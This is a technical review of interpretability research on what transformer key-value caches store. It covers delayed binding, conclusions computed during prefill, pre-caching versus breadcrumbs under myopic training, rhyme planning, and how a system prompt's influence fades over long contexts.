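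| What they changed | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| Query at the answer | 4.25 | 0.83 |
| Keys of the boxes | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Keys of the objects | 4.35 | 2.70 |
| Query, and keys of boxes and objects | 1.57 | 1.05 |

In Gemma-2-9B, changing either the query or the objects' keys redirected the answer, while changing both had much less effect, as expected if the head matches the ID in the query to the ID in the key. In Llama-3.1-8B, only changing the objects' keys had a clear effect. Changing the boxes' keys moved attention in both models but barely changed the answer, presumably because a box's value does not contain the object. Oh and Demberg see a weaker form of matching in Gemma-3-12B, but the evidence is thin. Changing the query switched the token that received the most attention in 4% of cases, compared with 8% for a change in a random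 direction.

Their patching experiments also suggest that the models keep the original pairs, store some information about the swap, and combine the two mainly when asked a question, rather than working out the new contents of every box when they read the swap. Replacing the vector at the end of the swap instruction had a limited effect, and only on questions about the box involved. Replacing the vector at the point of answering had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The object came from its original mention. Oh and Demberg found the same pattern with more boxes and an additional swap as a distraction, but they did not test longer series of changes or other operations, such as adding and removing objects.

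## Does the cache store conclusions as well as words?

In Oh and Demberg's experiments, the models mostly seemed to work out what each box contained only after a question was asked. A model can also draw a conclusion while it is still processing the text. Suppose a shop's policy lets an assistant cancel an order only if its status is "pending", and this order's status is "shipped". The text never states that the assistant must refuse to cancel, but a model can infer this during prefill and save the result in the entries of tokens that come after both facts. A *stored conclusion* is an inference saved in this way.

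To show that a model stores conclusions in its cache, researchers have to rule out two simpler explanations. The model might draw the conclusion from the original words only when it produces its answer, or the later cache entries might hold only copies of those words.

### Where information collects

Several earlier studies found that models collect information at particular tokens. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023) studied prompts that show a few labeled examples before a new case. The model collected information from the examples at the label words in early layers, then used that information in late layers to make its prediction. Blocking the flow of information into the label words in early layers made performance much worse.

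*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar pattern at commas in short stories about several characters' moods. Patching the phrases before the commas reduced performance by 38%. Patching only the values at the commas, with all attention weights frozen, reduced it by 37%, even though commas have no emotional meaning. Punctuation also mattered more as the text got longer. Its effect was 0.29 times the phrase's effect when no tokens were added and 1.15 times when 22 were added.

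*Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-2 still answered questions well when almost every vector in layers 7 to 11 was set to zero, as long as the vectors for periods and question marks were kept. It failed when only those punctuation vectors were set to zero. In a DeepSeek model, the punctuation vectors were enough only in the first and last layers. In a Gemma model, they were enough in three layers but weren't necessary in any of those three.

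Lindsey and colleagues (2025) also found information about planned rhymes at line breaks. These studies show where information collects, but a mood or a label is close to what is already in the text, while deciding whether to cancel an order requires combining a rule with a fact.

### Changing the order's status

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, uses the order example to study this kind of decision. The status is a field, meaning a piece of text whose value can change while the rest of the prompt stays the same. When it changes from "pending" to "shipped", the right action changes from canceling to refusing. Li compared four caches:

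| Cache | Entries for the status | Entries after the status | Decision recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Old | Old | 0 by definition |
| Field only | New | Old | About 0 |
| Everything after the field | New | Recomputed | 1.0 |
| Clean run on the new prompt | New | New | 1 by definition |

Decision recovery is the share of the change in the decision that a cache reproduces. If *m* is how strongly the model favors refusing over canceling, then

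$$R = \frac{m_{\text{test}} - m_{\text{stale}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{stale}}}$$

For example, if *m* is −4 with the stale cache, 4 with the clean one and −2 with the cache under test, the recovery is 2/8, or 0.25.

Refreshing only the field's own entries gave a recovery of −0.028 on Llama-3.1-8B, so the model acted as if the status had never changed. The final token therefore takes almost nothing directly from the status entry, even though the decision depends entirely on the status. The recovery of 1.0 from recomputing everything after the field is less informative, because the resulting cache is the same as the clean one, which guarantees that score.

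The result also held for two-step questions and for rules in conversational wording, where refreshing the field recovered between −0.012 and 0.054. It did not hold when the model only had to report something close to the field's own words. In that case, refreshing the field recovered 0.25 to 0.63. The final token can therefore read a field directly when the field contains the answer.

Model size may matter too. In Llama-3.1-70B, Li edited a field inside a document whose cache entries came from a separate run, and refreshing the field alone recovered 0.55. Li treats this as the same mechanism, but 0.55 is far from zero. All of these figures are for immediate answers. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing first, it read the field again, and refreshing that field was enough.

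### Copied words or a stored conclusion?

The later entries might hold only a copy of "shipped", which the model combines with the rule when it answers. To test this, Li kept the field fixed and changed the rule. The prompt concerns a customer-service account instead of an order. Its rule names one account role, such as "suspended user", for which the assistant must not issue refunds and must contact a human team. Changing the role named in the rule reverses the correct action, although the customer's role stays the same.

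Li then copied entries from one run into the other. The entries for the changed word in the rule had almost no effect on the decision, while the entries after it carried the whole change. The table shows the recovery in five models, along with the results of two further tests:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed word in the rule | −0.007 | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
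| All entries after that word | 1.004 | 1.009 | 0.998 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| Eight most influential positions | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Eight random positions | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Depth at which a probe finds the conclusion | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Depth at which the decision settles | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The customer's role was the same in both runs, so a copy of it cannot explain the change. But the later tokens could have copied the changed word from the rule, which would produce the same result in this test.

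Li's probes provide better evidence on this point. Li tested every combination of two customer roles and two versions of the rule, so each role and each version occurred equally often with each conclusion. The conclusion depends on whether the role matches the rule. If a vector held the role in one direction and the rule in another, with nothing about whether they matched, no linear probe could separate the conclusions. Li's linear probe separated them at tokens after the rule, so the model had already combined the role and the rule there.

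The last two rows of the table compare the depth at which this happens with the depth at which the model's decision settles. Depth is the fraction of layers completed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe found the conclusion at later tokens at 31% depth, while the final token's preference settled at 73%. The gap was about 12 layers in the Qwen and Llama models, which leaves room for the final token to attend to a conclusion already stored at other tokens. Part of the gap may come from the methods, because Li used a trained probe for the conclusion but a logit lens for the decision. A logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer, so it detects only information already in the form the model uses for output.

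To test how widely the conclusion is spread, Li also ranked the later positions by their individual effects and copied the top eight together. Positions chosen for their effect will do better than random ones, but it is notable that so few were enough, since the prompt Li prints is about 958 tokens long. Copying sixteen positions recovered 0.86 to 0.92 in the Qwen and Llama models.

In one case Li describes, the most influential positions were the punctuation at the end of the rule and the part of the final instruction that gives the answer format. The end of the rule comes before the customer's request, so a conclusion stored there would be general, such as that this account may not receive refunds. The final instruction comes after the request and just before the answer, so its tokens may simply show the model preparing its reply.

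The evidence that a few special positions hold the decision is weaker in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where eight random positions recovered about half of it. Li tested these two models on the order task, with 18 cases, and the others on the account task, so either the models or the task could explain the difference.

Finally, Li gave the models a false conclusion by keeping the entries for the field and everything before it, and replacing the later entries with those from a run with the opposite conclusion. The models' decisions matched the inserted entries rather than the field, with a recovery of 0.98 to 1.02 in the Qwen and Llama models. Replacing just the eight most influential positions reversed the decision in most cases.

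### Which components write and read the conclusion

Li looked for the responsible components in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using 12 cases, and found that a small group of heads in late layers reads the conclusion. In Llama, which has 1,024 heads, patching the output of one head at the final token recovered 0.19 of the decision. Patching three heads recovered 0.45, eight recovered 0.70 and twelve recovered 0.78. Patching twelve heads recovered 0.72 to 0.82 in the other models, and patching twelve random heads recovered almost nothing.

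Many more components write the conclusion, mostly in middle layers. Patching the strongest writing heads at one position recovered only 0.08 to 0.28, because other positions still held the original conclusion. Li also measured how much of the difference between the two conclusions' vectors came from attention and how much from the MLPs. Attention supplied about 60% in Llama and 82–92% in Gemma, but only about half in Qwen and Mistral. Attention must contribute something, because the customer's role and the rule are at other positions.

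To find out how the vectors encode the conclusion, Li trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Llama. Two of its features each separated the two conclusions perfectly, but setting the better one alone to its value for the opposite conclusion recovered almost none of the decision. Changing three features together recovered 0.30, ten recovered 0.50 and thirty recovered 0.54.

The same was true of single directions. Moving the model along the difference between the average vectors for the two conclusions recovered about 0.22 of the decision in Llama. A trained probe's direction recovered 0.02, hardly more than a random direction (0.01). Removing the difference direction from a normal run weakened the decision by only about 0.17, so the model also stores the conclusion in other ways. The difference direction had less effect in Gemma (0.10) and Mistral (0.07), and almost none in Qwen.

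In a final test, Li replaced entries with ones from different prompts. When the other prompt had the same conclusion, replacing everything after the rule changed the decision by only 0.02 to 0.04. When it had the opposite conclusion, replacing the most influential positions moved the decision by 0.68 to 0.82, and replacing the other later entries moved it by 0.18 to 0.32. The influential positions clearly matter most, but the effect of the other entries is too large to support Li's conclusion that the influential positions alone govern the decision.

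### Tests by other researchers

Li's detailed experiments used small sets of templated decisions and open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, tested a different kind of inference in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. They placed a short record in about 5,000 tokens of unrelated text, then changed a few words of the record. In the direct version, the changed words were the answer. In the derived version, the change replaced alias A with alias B, and an unchanged table just after it listed the value of each alias, so the answer changed from 4471 to 8730.

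Mao and colleagues refreshed the changed words and 32 random later positions. This recovered at least 98% of the change for direct questions but at most 8% for derived ones. This difference is consistent with Li's results, including the exception for lookup. When Mao and colleagues instead copied the eight most influential later positions from a correct cache, this recovered 92–97% of the change on derived questions.

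Their results do not support a special role for punctuation. Most of the influence came from content words, which a method that selects only delimiters leaves out. Recomputing the same eight positions inside the outdated cache recovered just 1–21%. A copied entry reflects everything the model computed to produce it, whereas a recomputed entry depends on its outdated neighbors. Patching a position can therefore show that it holds a usable result without showing that the model made the inference there.

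Zhou and colleagues provide evidence from longer chains of facts. When they recomputed later entries with the old record hidden, accuracy on historical answers fell in smaller models too, by 41 points in Qwen3-4B and 20 in Llama-3.2-3B. In a related test, they deleted the old records before recomputing. The historical answer still appeared in the remaining text in 520 of 600 cases, and almost all of the loss came from these cases, so the models had lost the link to the right name. However, the original entries could have held this link as a copy of the old record, without holding the answer to the question.

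Experiments on deletion have the same ambiguity. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a deleted passage can still influence answers, but the influence could come from copied words, from conclusions or from both.

Filler text avoids much of this ambiguity because it contains no relevant words. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). They put dots or a counting sequence between a question and its answer. In one task, DeepSeek had to recall a number and add another to it, as in "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Its accuracy rose from 54% without filler to about 72% with it. On small systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31% to 61%.

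With a logit lens, Brauer and colleagues saw intermediate results at the dots. When DeepSeek added two facts, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and their sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

They then copied only the filler's cache entries between questions that shared the added number but needed different facts. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers. For the equations, where the model had to calculate the intermediate value, the other answer rose from 236th to 15th. This is strong evidence that cache entries can hold calculated results that the model uses. But the model gave the other answer in only 13% of the fact questions and 6% of the equations, so the filler is only one of the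 sources that determine the answer.

Cai and Cai used a stricter test, in which the original fact is no longer in the cache when the model answers. To find out whether later entries hold a result or only copies, they gave two registers opposite states and had a later statement refer to one of them at random. A linear probe on that statement's values can identify the right state only if the model has combined the reference with the registers' states. The probe was right 99–100% of the time for all 16 wordings on four models. A probe on the entry just before the statement, which came after both registers but before the reference, was right at most 63% of the time.

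The models often failed to use what the probe could read. Their own answers were right between 39% and 98% of the time, depending on the wording. When Qwen3-8B had to recover a state from the remaining entries, it was right 93% of the time with two possible states but did no better than guessing with four or eight. It never recovered a three-digit number exactly, although probes could still read much of this information.

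Verdicts that the model had to derive were even harder to recover. Without an instruction to reach a verdict while reading, Qwen3-8B recovered it 54% of the time, about the level of guessing. Adding a note to the text with an instruction to work out the verdict raised this to 70%. In Li's experiments, the prompts contain a binding rule, a request and an instruction to decide, and the final token can attend to all the later entries. This may be why the stored conclusions there had such a large effect.

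Cai and Cai found no sign that ordinary conversation produces the same effect. For 1,269 questions about long dialogues, they removed every turn that stated the answer. Entries computed with the full dialogue present were no more useful than entries computed from the remaining turns alone, to within about 0.03. In 247 records of a model using tools, they also removed the tool output in which the answer first appeared. The model still favored the right answer in 242 of them, but in 232 the answer was also written elsewhere in the text.

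## Do models store information on purpose for later tokens?

Cache entries can hold results that later tokens use, such as conclusions. The model may have learned to compute these results early because they help later tokens, which is what "on purpose" means here, or they may be by-products of predicting the next token. The evidence suggests that small models store little on purpose when processing ordinary text and that larger models store more. A few models also store information about a coming rhyme at the end of the previous line.

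### How a later prediction trains an earlier entry

During training, a model predicts every token of a text from the tokens before it. The loss ℓ*ⱼ* measures its error at position *j*, and gradient descent adjusts the weights θ to lower the total loss. All positions share the same weights, but suppose for a moment that each position *i* had its own copy, θ*ᵢ*. The gradient is then a sum over pairs of positions:

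$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with *j* = *i* train the computation at position *i* to improve the prediction made there. The terms with *j* > *i* train it to improve later predictions, and their signal can reach position *i* only by passing back through attention, and therefore through the keys and values saved at that position.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations of how information useful to later tokens gets into earlier positions. Under **pre-caching**, the model learns to compute a feature because later tokens will need it, even if the feature doesn't help predict the next token and uses capacity that could have improved that prediction. Under **breadcrumbs**, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help with later ones.

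If the first line of a couplet is about fear and ends in "fright", the subject of fear helps predict both the next few words and later ones, so it could be a breadcrumb. The sound "-ight" does little to predict the comma after "fright", but it limits the last word of the second line. If the model prepares the sound for later use at this point, pre-caching is a more likely explanation than a breadcrumb.

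Predicting future tokens from a model's current state does not by itself show that the model stored information for them on purpose. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on three models to predict the token a given distance ahead in ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies.

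### Myopic training

To separate the two explanations, Wu and colleagues used "myopic" training, in which each position attends to earlier ones as usual but its loss sends no gradient back into their residual streams. Later positions can still learn to use what earlier positions compute, and their losses still train the key and value matrices. But training doesn't reward earlier positions for computing anything that only later tokens need. The myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between a myopic model and a normal one, therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

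They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number *x*ₙ and a flag that is on with probability *p*. The correct output is

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) & \text{if the flag is on} \\ x_n & \text{if it is off} \end{cases}$$

A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing sin(10*x*ₙ) at every position in the first layer and adding up the ten saved results in the second. The sine is useless at position *n* itself. A model that doesn't compute the sines in advance has to compute all ten at once in the second layer.

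With *p* = 0.3, the normal model's scaled loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. With *p* = 0.01, later tokens never use about 90% of the sines (0.99¹⁰), yet the normal model's loss was still much lower (0.096 against 1.10). Linear probes could also recover the sine from the normal model's first-layer output, and they could not have computed it from *x* because sin(10*x*) has almost no linear relationship to *x*.

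The gap was much smaller in language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on web text:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Normal | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Trained only on the present, but reading a normal model's past states | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the normal model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model gets 1.93 of this, or 94%, from breadcrumbs alone. In the third row, a model that could ignore later tokens while still reading states prepared by a normal model had a loss only 0.02 lower than the normal model's. The normal model therefore seems to give up very little accuracy on the next token to help later ones.

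However, the training texts were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment did not test whether models store information for use hundreds of tokens later. In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from 70 million upward. Wu and colleagues started from normally trained versions of these models instead of training from scratch, so part of the gap may come from disrupting what the models had already learned.

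The effect was larger in multiplication. Padding the numbers with extra zeros made normal models more accurate, apparently because they used the additional positions for computation. But it reduced the myopic model's accuracy on products of two five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%. Training did not reward that model for computing anything at a zero beyond what it needed to predict the next zero, and the longer input may have made the relevant digits harder to find. These results suggest that pre-caching may also explain why filler text helps larger models.

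### Tracing a feature to its cause in training

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) add a third explanation, called circuit sharing. Because all positions use the same weights, a feature that the model learns for one position can also appear at positions where it has no use. They split the gradient for a feature at a given layer and position into three parts. The direct part comes from the next token's loss and passes through that layer and position. The pre-cached part passes through the same place but comes from the losses of later tokens. The shared part does not pass through it.

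To find out which part produced a feature, Rofin and colleagues train a model and fit a linear probe *w* for the feature. They then repeat the training run exactly, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. At each step *t*, they compare the probe's reading of the residual stream *r* with its reading in the finished model:

$$R_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(w \cdot r_t - w \cdot r_{\text{final}}\bigr)^2$$

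Each part of the gradient is credited with the reduction in *R* from its share of the weight update, summed over the whole training run.

They applied this to a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some pieces could change color without affecting which moves are legal next. The model represented these pieces too, although less reliably than the others. The direct part's contribution to representing them was indistinguishable from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.69 to 2.74. The pre-cached part (0.55 to 3.05) and the shared part (2.93 to 9.91) both contributed. So a model can store information before it is needed, partly because the information helps predict later moves and partly because the model uses the same weights at every position.

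Another task required something like an induction head. The model read a random string and then had to report which token had most often followed "A". Normal models got the first answer right at least 99% of the time, and myopic models 76%. Recording the previous token does not help predict the next one in a random string, so only the losses on later tokens train the model to do it. The previous token is immediately useful in ordinary text, so induction heads could form there from breadcrumbs.

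On simple children's stories, myopic models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal models. This gap is about six times as large as the gap in GPT-2, but the two methods may not be equivalent. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after the model computes keys and values, which would also stop later losses from training the matrices that produce them. Information about parts of speech and grammatical roles came mainly from the direct part. In the middle layers, information about a token's position in the story depended more on the pre-cached part.

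Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so for Gemma 2 2B they used the finished model. They removed one sparse-autoencoder feature at position *i* and measured *d*ⱼ, the change in the model's predicted probabilities for token *j*. The ratio

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

is high when the feature mainly affects later predictions. If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.1 and later ones by 0.3 in total, *Q* is 3. A feature for the word "An" had a *Q* of 0.011, while one for class and method definitions in computer code had a *Q* of about 13,700.

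Rofin and colleagues then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. Features with a high *Q* contributed less than features with a low *Q* at every distance. They call this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than planning.

The evidence is less direct than that, because *Q* describes what a feature does over about ten tokens in the finished model, not why the model learned it. Rofin and colleagues say *Q* cannot account for all of training. A map fitted to general text could also miss a feature that matters only in a rare situation, such as the end of a line of poetry.

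### Planned rhymes

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, describe a 2025 Anthropic study that found planning in this situation. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed as well as the rhyme itself.

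They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same kind of change at other tokens had no effect. After the first word of the second line, the model can read this plan only from the line break's cache entry. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems studied.

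Most open models don't use the line break in this way. Ma and Rui replaced a token's vectors in every layer with those from a line ending in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". They then counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word:

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
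| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Replacing the last word's vectors amounts to changing the word, so the first column shows only that the model uses that entry, not that it has planned anything. The second column is better evidence of a plan. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information much. In that model, five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break.

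Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models by adding steering vectors and found a pronounced effect at the line break in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, two heads read the rhyme information back while the model writes the second line. Patching just these heads reproduced 59–93% of the steering effect in four examples. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line.

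The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied mostly don't retrieve the rhyme sound until the second line is nearly finished. Features that mark the approaching end of the line then make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it retrieves the sound. Changing the rhyme features at that position changed the final rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models. It also changed the words in between, but the new words did not make the new rhyme easier to complete.

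### Planning without pre-caching

These findings conflict only if one takes Rofin and colleagues' conclusion to mean that language models never plan ahead. The myopia gap measures how much later losses improve a model's average predictions, and rhymes make up very little of ordinary text, so a model could plan every rhyme and still have a small gap.

Their conclusion about rhymes may apply only to the model they tested. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" influenced only the final word. But the same model seemed to plan in some programming tasks. When it wrote code to sort pairs by their second element, a feature for the "1" in `x[1]` became active several tokens before the model wrote it.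 Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma that leads to the "1".

A plan can also be a breadcrumb. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". At this point, features for "accountant" are already active in Qwen-3 14B, and they make the model choose "an" over "a". Suppressing such features made "an" less likely. This is planning, since a word the model has not yet written affects an earlier one. But it also improves the next prediction, so the direct part of the gradient could be enough to train it.

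A rhyme that the model represents at a line break is a better candidate for pre-caching, because its main effect comes several tokens later, but experiments on a finished model cannot identify which part of the gradient produced that representation. A more direct test would be to retrain a model that plans rhymes, this time without gradients from losses at later tokens. None of these studies did so.

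Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may put little pressure on models to plan because the model always continues from the correct text. If it wrongly favors "a" before "accountant", the text still supplies "an", so the mistake does not make "accountant" harder to predict. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own output and has to continue from its mistakes. They expect this to create more pressure to plan, but they did not test it.

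## How long does an early entry keep its influence?

A cache entry affects later tokens only if they still attend to it. The entry never changes, but it shares each new token's attention with a growing number of other entries. If a head gave every entry the same weight, a prompt of *P* tokens would get a share of *P*/(*P* + *t*) after *t* further tokens. A 100-token prompt would have half the weight after 100 more tokens and 1% after 9,900. Researchers call this effect "dilution".

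Real heads favor some entries over others, so a relevant entry can keep much more than an equal share. But many weakly relevant entries can still outweigh it together. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Each Token Count*, consider *u* useful entries and *m* irrelevant ones whose scores are at most Δ below the best useful score. They prove that the irrelevant entries take at least

$$\frac{r}{1+r}, \qquad r = e^{-\Delta}\,\frac{m}{u}$$

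of the weight. With one useful entry and 1,000 irrelevant ones that each score 3 lower, *r* is about 50, so the useful entry gets at most 2%.

### Instruction drift

System prompts come at the start of a conversation but are supposed to apply throughout, so dilution could make models gradually stop following them. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with different instructions talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers attributed this partly to declining attention to the system prompts.

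*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in newer models over 50 turns. A simulated user gave one rule in the first turn, such as a limit on the length of answers, and then asked everyday questions. Averaged over 11 models, the share of answers that followed the rule fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user replaced the rule every 10 turns, the share returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. The models could therefore still follow a recent instruction late in a conversation, although the share often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start.

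Additional turns alone may lower performance only slightly. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that agents scored 0.778 when they received a task in a single message and 0.734 when the user sent further messages that didn't change the task. They scored 0.469 when the user changed the task over the same number of turns.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested whether models had lost access to their instructions. Seven models developed research proposals under fixed constraints while the user kept asking for more novelty or another component. After six turns, the proposals scored about 0.33 points lower for adherence on a 0-to-4 scale than when the user only wrote "Continue". When asked to restate the constraints in a separate branch of the conversation, the models were about 97% correct. Yet many of their proposals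 stretched or broke a constraint that the model could restate. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's.

Some kinds of instruction also last longer than others. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), models received a file of eight formatting rules early in a simulated debugging session, then about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it always included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any point.

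Gamage attributes the decline to dilution, but both rules were in the same file, so dilution alone does not explain why only one of them faded. The rule requiring the incident number may have lasted because each answer that included the number added a fresh copy of it to the text, while obeying the ban added nothing to copy. In tests on two other models, Gamage replaced the tool descriptions with neutral ones of similar length and found that the content of the added text accounted for 62–100% of the effect.

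A model can also refresh an old fact by restating it. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) has the model write out the relevant earlier turn before it answers. Attention to any single turn falls as the dialogue grows, but the new copy is nearby, so it receives attention again.

Other failures look like an early entry losing its influence but have different causes. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), GPT-5-Mini departed from its goal when the system prompt left one requirement unstated, but kept to the goal when the prompt stated it. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes agents running a simulated vending-machine business. Some of the agents fell into loops from which they rarely recovered, and these breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the context window was.

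### The no-hair theorem

Conversations mix dilution with changing requests and with the model's own earlier answers. To isolate the effect of the prompt, Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, ran models on two different prompts followed by the same text. One prompt might say that it was raining in Paris and the other that it was snowing, with an identical Wikipedia passage after each. Any difference between the residual streams at the same word of the passage must then come from the prompts. (The name refers to black holes, which retain only a few properties of the matter that formed them.)

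If *h* and *h′* are the residual-stream vectors in the two runs, *t* tokens after the prompt, the size of the difference falls approximately as a power of *t*:

$$\delta(t) = \lVert h'(t) - h(t)\rVert \;\propto\; t^{-\alpha}$$

Pure dilution gives α = 1 over long distances, so the difference shrinks to a tenth when *t* grows tenfold. With α = 0.6, it shrinks to a quarter, and with α = 0.35, to a little under half. Xiang estimated α from the part of the difference that was the same for several passages. The estimates used Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and passages of up to about 2,000 tokens.

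Beyond the first layers, α was roughly 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, so training makes the difference fade faster. The rate hardly depends on how much the prompts differ. In layer 11 of the trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differed in one word.

Prompt information can reach a later token by two paths. On the direct path, the token attends to the prompt's own entries. On the relay path, it attends to entries in the passage that have already taken in information from the prompt. The table shows α for Pythia-160m, along with the relay path's share of the squared difference at the end of the passage:

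| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α, untrained | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| α, trained | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Relay share, untrained | 2% | 73% | 87% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
| Relay share, trained | 3% | 41% | 50% | 56% | 53% | 53% |

The relayed part is almost absent in the first layer because the passage's entries there are still the same in both runs. In the higher layers of the untrained model, it hardly fades, which explains the low exponents. It starts to fade after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens of training. In the fully trained model, the direct and relayed parts partly cancel each other, so Xiang considers only their sum reliable.

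Xiang also proves an upper limit on the difference after the last of *L* layers:

$$\delta_L(t) \le C\,\frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

Here *C* depends on the model's weights but not on *P* or *t*. The proof proceeds layer by layer. At each layer, the difference at position *t* has three sources: the difference already present there, an average of the differences at earlier positions in the passage, and attention to the prompt. The last source is at most proportional to *P*/*t* because attention scores have a maximum size. The average of 1/*j* over the first *t* positions is about (ln *t*)/*t*, so each additional layer adds at most one factor of ln *t*.

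At the lengths Xiang measured, the bound is too loose to predict or contradict the exponents in the table. It limits the difference only when *t* is much larger than *P*e^Δ, where Δ is now the gap between a query's highest and lowest scores. In the first three layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the median gap was 17 to 18, so e^Δ was more than 10 million.

An experiment that cancels dilution gives more direct evidence for it. Xiang added ln((*q* + 1)/*P*) to the score that a query at position *q* gives to each prompt entry after the first. Under uniform attention, this keeps the prompt's total share roughly constant as the text grows. In layer 11, α fell from 0.35 to 0.06 in the untrained model and from 0.65 to 0.25 in the trained one. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage. This lowered the trained model's α only to 0.53, and it probably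 had some effect because those entries already carried information from the prompt.

The boost also makes the model worse at predicting the passage. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 16.1%, compared with 10.3% for the control. At half strength, the boost raised perplexity by only 2.6% and still lowered α to 0.48. When Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was told to answer only in French, the same half-strength boost raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In a test over eight turns with a larger model, however, a constant boost worked about as well as one that grew with the text.

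A prompt can also influence later output through the text it leads to. When models wrote their own continuations, a classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text about 81–84% of the time after 512 tokens, but it could not identify the prompt's details. A model that has begun in French tends to continue in French because the recent text is French, even if the prompt itself has little direct influence.

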